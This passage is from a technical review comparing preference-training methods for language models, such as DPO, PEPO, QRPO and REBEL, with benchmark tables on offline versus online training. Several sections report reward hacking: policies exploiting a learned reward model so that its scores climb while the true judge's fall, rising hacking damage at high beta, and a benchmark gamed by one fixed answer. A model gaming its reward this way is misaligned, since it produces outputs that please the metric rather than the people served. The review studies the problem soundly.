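where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the unknown distribution of responses in the dataset. Suppose the dataset contains A and B equally often and never contains C. A policy that writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time has a $C^*$ of 1.36, which indicates good coverage. For a policy that sometimes writes C, the value is infinite. Existing guarantees for DPO depend on the worst value over all policies, so one missing response can make them useless. PEPO's guarantee depends only on the policy used for comparison. With enough data, PEPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

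Barla and colleagues prove this only for a setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, in which nothing learned about one response carries over to another. For $N$ preference pairs, the error bound grows with

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*e^{R}\,|X|\,|Y|^2}{N}},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses. With $10^{50}$ possible responses of ten tokens, no realistic dataset would make this small. The theorem would also require an ensemble of more than 800 members, while two or three worked best in the experiments. The theory explains why the method might work, but it gives no usable guarantee for a language model.

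On UltraFeedback, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when the ensemble was large enough, while DPO's fell. The table compares PEPO with two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation, each at its best point in training. The win rates are against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1% | 87.2% |
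| χPO | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| DPO with added imitation training | 69.7% | 72.4% |

PEPO generates every answer more slowly because several versions of the model must run together. It also doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further. Each version learns from part of the same dataset, so a bias throughout the data, such as a preference for longer answers, would probably affect every version and remain after they vote.

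### Worst-case rewards for each response

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply pessimism to individual responses. They give each estimated reward $\hat r(x,y)$ an uncertainty $\kappa(x,y)$ and assume that the true reward lies within that distance of the estimate. In the worst case, every reward is at the bottom of its range, so the optimal policy is

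$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 1.6, and B scores 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Subtracting the uncertainty gives worst-case rewards of 0.4 and 0.3. The gap falls from 1.5 to 0.1, and the policy moves 1 nat towards A instead of 15.

The uncertainties come from a network in which responses are points and comparisons are links between them. The reward of a response with few links to the others is more uncertain. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the resulting ranges contain the true rewards with high probability if the comparisons connect all of a prompt's responses.

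That condition is a problem for ordinary preference data because when a prompt has only one pair, the two responses have the same number of comparisons and therefore the same uncertainty. Subtracting this uncertainty from both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the method does not affect the responses' relative probabilities. The method can help only when some responses to a prompt have more or better-connected comparisons than others.

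The tests so far are small. In a simulated grid with safe and risky actions, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and cut violations of the safety constraint by 73%. A second test adjusted the outputs of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a measure of ambiguity in place of the theoretical uncertainty. The model's accuracy at ranking preferred responses stayed at 58%. The gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses grew from 21.97 to as much as 23.05, although pessimism should make a policy more cautious.

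### When online training follows

Stronger restraint during offline training may not protect a policy from reward hacking when it later trains online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained reasoning models with DPO at a low, medium or high beta, then trained them online against a proxy reward. A higher beta restrains the policy more during DPO, but the paper's measure of hacking damage rose from 31.1 at low beta to 43.0 at medium beta and 145.8 at high beta.

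The paper argues that a high beta causes extra reward hacking by making the policy's responses less varied and pushing them away from the reward model's training data, which makes its scores less reliable. The paper's own measurements contradict part of this, because the responses were slightly closer to that data at high beta (a distance of 0.163) than at low beta (0.175). The cause of the extra hacking remains unclear, but the result suggests that developers should not choose beta from offline results alone if they plan to continue training online.

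## Final policy quality under labels, scores and fresh samples

Two large comparisons from 2025 tested whether scores train better policies than labels in offline training. Both used the most direct method, which is to give every training method the same reward model and compare the finished policies. Neither found a general advantage for methods that use the size of a score.

### Exact scores against hard labels

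Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA used the same reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, to score the training responses and to evaluate the final policies. By design, this made the training scores the gold reward, so they contained no errors.

To make the starting policies, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses from another NVIDIA model. Each fine-tuned model then wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the winner and a random one the loser. The researchers ran every offline method for one pass over this data and tuned its settings on separate prompts.

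The table shows how often each policy's responses scored higher than the starting model's. The "chat" columns cover 1,024 held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the "AlpacaEval" columns cover that benchmark's 805 prompts, again with the NVIDIA reward model as the judge.

| Method | 8B, chat | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, chat | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
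| SimPO | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Soft label | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Soft label, four responses | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Squared error | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Squared error, four responses | 60.1% | 63.8% | 76.1% | 73.4% |

For the 8B model, DPO, SimPO and the soft-label loss are too close to separate, with 95% confidence intervals of one or two points either way. Squared error did clearly worse, scoring 7.2 points below DPO on the chat prompts. The pattern was similar at 70B, where DPO had the best results, but the budget allowed only one final run per method at that size. A separate 8B run of DPO, the first round of another experiment, reached 68.0% on the chat prompts instead of 70.5%, so a difference of two or three points between single runs is weak evidence that one method is better.

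Even exact scores, then, did not beat hard labels.

### Four methods with one reward model

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. REBEL and QRPO trained on ArmoRM's scores, while DPO and SimPO trained on labels derived from those scores.

The researchers ran each method 54 times for every combination of model and chat dataset, using nine settings of the learning rate and beta in each of six data conditions. In some runs, they first fine-tuned the policy on the winning responses. The training responses came from the dataset, from the best and worst of six policy responses, or from a random pair of policy responses. The researchers used a validation set to choose each method's best run.

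The first four results columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems, for which the Llama model trained on pass rates instead of ArmoRM scores.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 18.1% | 27.6% | 27.2% | 20.9% |
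| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO did best with Llama but had no clear lead with Mistral. With Mistral, QRPO was 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on Magpie-Air and tied with DPO and SimPO on UltraFeedback. Without the length correction, Mistral's win rate on Magpie-Air was 46.6% with QRPO and 49.8% with DPO, with standard errors of 1.8 points.

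Of the four methods, only REBEL trains on the size of the score gaps. It came last in three of the four chat comparisons, and its largest lead over DPO in them was 0.1 points. Gao and colleagues had found a 3.4-point advantage for REBEL on the same benchmark, so its value seems to depend on the model and training data.

Scores gave mixed results in programming, even though a program's pass rate is a natural score and should favour them. REBEL's pass rate was 4.1 points lower than DPO's. QRPO's was 2.5 points higher than DPO's, with error bars of 1.0 and 1.4 points. Training only to imitate correct programs lowered the pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%, so all four methods benefited from training on worse programs as well.

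QRPO's results are not evidence that score gaps help, because QRPO converts scores to quantiles, which discards the gaps. If the size of a score were the main advantage, REBEL should have done better. QRPO's lead with Llama may come from its pointwise targets, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

The source of the responses often mattered more than the loss function. A stronger model wrote the responses in Magpie-Air, and most methods got their best results using them directly. UltraFeedback's responses were worse than those the starting models could already write. Imitating its preferred responses cut Llama's length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 9.8% and Mistral's from 27.2% to 13.4%. Most methods did best on UltraFeedback when the policy's own responses replaced those in the dataset.

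### Why score gaps may help so little

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) makes a reasonable argument that score gaps should help, because they teach REBEL how much better one response is than another, and this should carry over to unfamiliar prompts better than the implicit reward DPO learns. That paper studies online training, so it doesn't explain why the advantage is so hard to find on fixed data. Researchers have only partly tested several possible explanations.

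**Pair selection already uses the scores.** Choosing the highest-scoring response as the winner removes many of the near-ties on which a hard label is most misleading, which leaves less to gain from training on the scores themselves. If five responses have normally distributed scores, two random ones are within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other about 5.6% of the time. This falls to 2.9% for the best response and a random other one, and to about six in a million for the best and the worst.

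Nobody has directly compared labels and scores on both random and selected pairs. Matrenok and colleagues trained on both kinds of pair, but their main results include only the best run for each method. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating gap and found little effect on the win rate, but all their runs used hard labels.

**The labels in NVIDIA's experiment had no noise.** The judge was a fixed function that always chose the response with the higher score, so the labels were never wrong, though they could leave out the size of a preference. The win rate also ignored size, counting only which response scored higher. Human labels are much less consistent. When Zhang drew labels at random from known preference probabilities, soft labels did help, and mixing them with hard labels helped more when 30% of the labels were wrong. These results give this explanation some experimental support.

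NVIDIA's soft-label and squared-error runs used the same scores, and the soft-label runs did 5.8 points better at 8B and 6.6 points better at 70B on the chat prompts. The loss function must account for most of that difference. Very large score gaps are a plausible reason, because squared error gives them much larger gradients, but the researchers didn't test this by capping the largest gaps and retraining. Large gaps also wouldn't explain why soft labels only matched DPO.

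**Tuning removes differences of scale.** In NVIDIA's comparison, each method used its own best value of beta, which corrects for scores that are uniformly too large or too small. Sun and colleagues also tuned the multiplier $\eta$ for soft labels. At $\eta = 100$, the largest value they tried, a score gap of 0.2 gives a soft label of almost exactly 100%. Gaps of this size matter here, because DPO raised the 8B model's average score by only 0.22. With a large enough $\eta$, the soft-label loss is nearly the same as DPO's, so tuning could produce a tie by removing the information that soft labels add. Testing this would require results at several fixed values of $\eta$, not just the best one.

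**The best response may be easier to learn than the exact probability of every response.** Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, distinguishes recovering the optimal KL-regularised policy, which gives every response the right probability, from learning a reward function that ranks the best response first. Existing guarantees for the full policy require a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to reach an expected error of $\varepsilon$. Kang proves that the number needed to identify the best response grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

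Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% would therefore take 100 times as many comparisons for the full policy, but only about twice as many for the best response. In the example with responses A to E, a reward model that ranks A first correctly identifies the best response, even if its gap between A and E is far too large. If benchmarks mostly measure whether a policy has learned what the best answers look like, learning the exact gaps may improve the results very little.

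Kang's theorem assumes that the best response beats every alternative by a minimum amount. This assumption is hard to satisfy in ordinary writing, where changing one word can give an almost equally good answer. The theorem also applies to the response the reward model ranks highest, not the responses a trained policy samples. Kang illustrates the result with a simulation, so the explanation remains untested for language models.

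### Online training with the true judge

Changing where the responses came from had a larger effect than changing the offline loss. Sun and colleagues repeated their training online, with the current policy writing four responses to each prompt and a reward model scoring them. One set of runs used the true judge as the reward model, and the other used a model trained on the offline preference pairs. The table shows win rates on the chat prompts, with four responses per prompt in every row.

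| Training | Source of scores | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, soft label | True judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Online, soft label | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online, squared error | True judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online, soft label | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online, squared error | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With the true judge, online training beat offline training at both model sizes. The 70B online runs used at most 250 steps of 64 prompts each, about 13% of the prompts in the offline dataset. Squared error nearly matched soft labels in the 8B model. At 70B it was 7.2 points behind, and several of its runs crashed during training.

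The comparison is unequal in one respect, because the true judge scored every new response. When the true judge is people, they cannot keep scoring responses throughout training, so a developer usually has to train a reward model on existing labels. In NVIDIA's experiment, policies trained with such a reward model barely improved on the starting model. The 8B policy's win rate was 57.3%, 13 points below offline DPO's.

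The cause was reward hacking. As training went on, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. The reported win rates come from the best checkpoint on validation prompts, so stopping at the right time did not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues call their reward model training naive and leave better methods to later work. The result therefore shows what can happen with an ordinary reward model and may not hold for better ones.

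They also ran offline training in rounds. Each round included new prompts, and the true judge scored each new batch of responses. The table gives win rates against the original starting model on the chat prompts.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, 8B | 68.0% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| Offline soft labels, 70B | 75.9% | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Online soft labels, 70B | 85.7% | 88.3% | 90.1% |

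By the third round, offline training had caught up with online training on these prompts, but online training was still slightly ahead on the AlpacaEval prompts, at 93.8% against 92.2%. Sun and colleagues recommend the offline version for developers who can collect new human labels in every round. They recommend online training in rounds for developers who have a strong reward model or an automatic check of correctness.

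### When a learned judge helps

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the same pairs as DPO and still improved the policy, using Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned model. For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries, ranked them with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst.

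In three training runs judged by GPT-4o, the method Swamy and colleagues call online DPO beat DPO trained on the original labels, with the same settings and number of training steps. Applying it to a policy already trained with DPO also worked better than giving DPO a second pass over its data. Despite the name, each run appears to use one batch of responses generated in advance, like a single round of iterative DPO.

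They then tested several explanations. One was that extra training examples made optimisation easier, but adding enough prompts to nearly triple the training set barely changed the win rate. They also tested whether the reward model's advantage depended on varied training data by building a narrower dataset from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Another round of training still improved the DPO policy, though a round starting from the original model only matched DPO.

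They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward function can be learned from fewer examples, and training against it limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. Razin and colleagues had rejected a similar idea as the reason implicit rewards rank responses poorly, but allowed that it could still affect the quality of trained policies.

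It is not clear why a learned reward model helped Swamy and colleagues but failed in NVIDIA's experiment. Label noise cannot explain NVIDIA's failure, since those labels were exact. NVIDIA's policies generated new responses at every step, which probably contributed by giving them far more chances to exploit errors in the reward model than a single batch would. The tasks also differed, and short summaries may be easier for a reward model to score accurately than open-ended chat. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

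The quality of the reward model matters too. In Zhang's experiments, iterative DPO with a learned reward model beat every offline method on clean labels but fell far behind when 45% of the labels were wrong. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a weak language model to label the responses for training a stronger one, Qwen2.5-3B. Here too, training on the offline dataset gave consistently better results than training on the stronger model's new responses. The weak model had learned to judge from the offline data, and the new responses looked different from anything in it.

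### How often to generate new responses

Training can benefit from new responses without being fully online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model that generated responses received the latest weights, from never (offline) to after every step (fully online). They also tested Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average for its group.

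For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the correct one. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges. A dash means the paper reports no result for that setting.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o |
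|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO, new weights every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| DPO, new weights every 5 steps | – | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1% |

Updating the generating model every 10 steps was nearly as good as updating it after every step. Updating it every 100 steps was enough in mathematics, but training was unstable at that interval in chat. Less frequent updates make training more efficient because the model can write all the responses for an interval in parallel.

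Online DPO did at least as well as GRPO on these benchmarks, even though GRPO uses numerical scores and DPO uses only a winner and a loser. The two methods differ in other ways, but this is another case where scores brought no clear advantage over labels.

The size of the online advantage in chat may partly reflect the small number of prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000, which 32 training steps covered, so a full run of 1,500 steps used each prompt about 47 times. In offline training, the responses always came from the starting model, so repetition probably added little. NVIDIA's offline runs used 120,000 prompts once each, and the gap between offline and online training there was about 8 points.

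New responses can also help outside ordinary chat when the scores are reliable. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures and scored its predictions by TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. With 100 scored predictions, offline and online DPO did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many predictions were scored. These results are averages over five runs on only one protein.

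Offline data can also work well if the policy wrote it. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on its own responses and improved its results in 10 of 14 settings. When the responses came from a different model, aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to who wrote the responses rather than their quality. However, aya-3B is the smaller model, so its responses may also have been worse. The Magpie-Air results also show that another model's responses can be very useful when that model is stronger.

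### Limits of the evaluations

In many of these experiments, the judge also supplied the training signal. NVIDIA did this on purpose, to measure how well each method optimises a known goal. A high win rate in this setup shows that a policy has learned what the reward model rewards, but doesn't show that people find its answers better. Model judges can also rank methods differently. For Mistral trained on Magpie-Air, DPO had the highest length-controlled ArmoRM score, while QRPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

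A separate benchmark avoids this circularity but can miss real differences. Sun and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fluctuated during training with no clear trend, while the true judge's scores rose steadily.

Tsai and colleagues cite research which found that a language-model judge favours models trained on its own data. Their main experiment used GPT-4o as both rater and judge, and three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate from 31.7% to 45.3%, above the result for the 70B version. When they replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the source of training ratings and model answers, the policy kept 62% of the gain, and in the same experiment with Mistral models it kept 82%. The smaller gains could come from removing the judge's favouritism or from using a weaker model to rate and write the training data.

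AlpacaEval can also reward useless answers. Tsai and colleagues point to a test in which a program achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% by giving the same specially written answer to every prompt. Ordinary training is unlikely to find that answer, but a policy can still learn habits that the judge rates more highly than users would.

Most of the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA's 70B results are the main exception, and each comes from a single run. Tuning can also affect results as much as the choice of method. Tsai and colleagues tried online DPO with only a limited learning-rate search, and the policy ended up worse than the starting model. They drew no conclusion about the method because other researchers have had good results with it.

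The settings that produce the best benchmark results may also be unsuitable for large training projects. Most of the best models in the QRPO comparison used a low beta and a fixed dataset, whereas Matrenok and colleagues recommend a higher beta and repeated rounds for models that handle many kinds of task. The methods could rank differently under the recommended settings.

Finally, most of the tasks are chat, and chat scores can improve while performance on other tasks gets worse. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat prompts, the model's AlpacaEval win rate nearly doubled with GPT-4o as the judge, but its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this loss, and the model reached 57.3% on MATH-500 and a 65.6% win rate on AlpacaEval.
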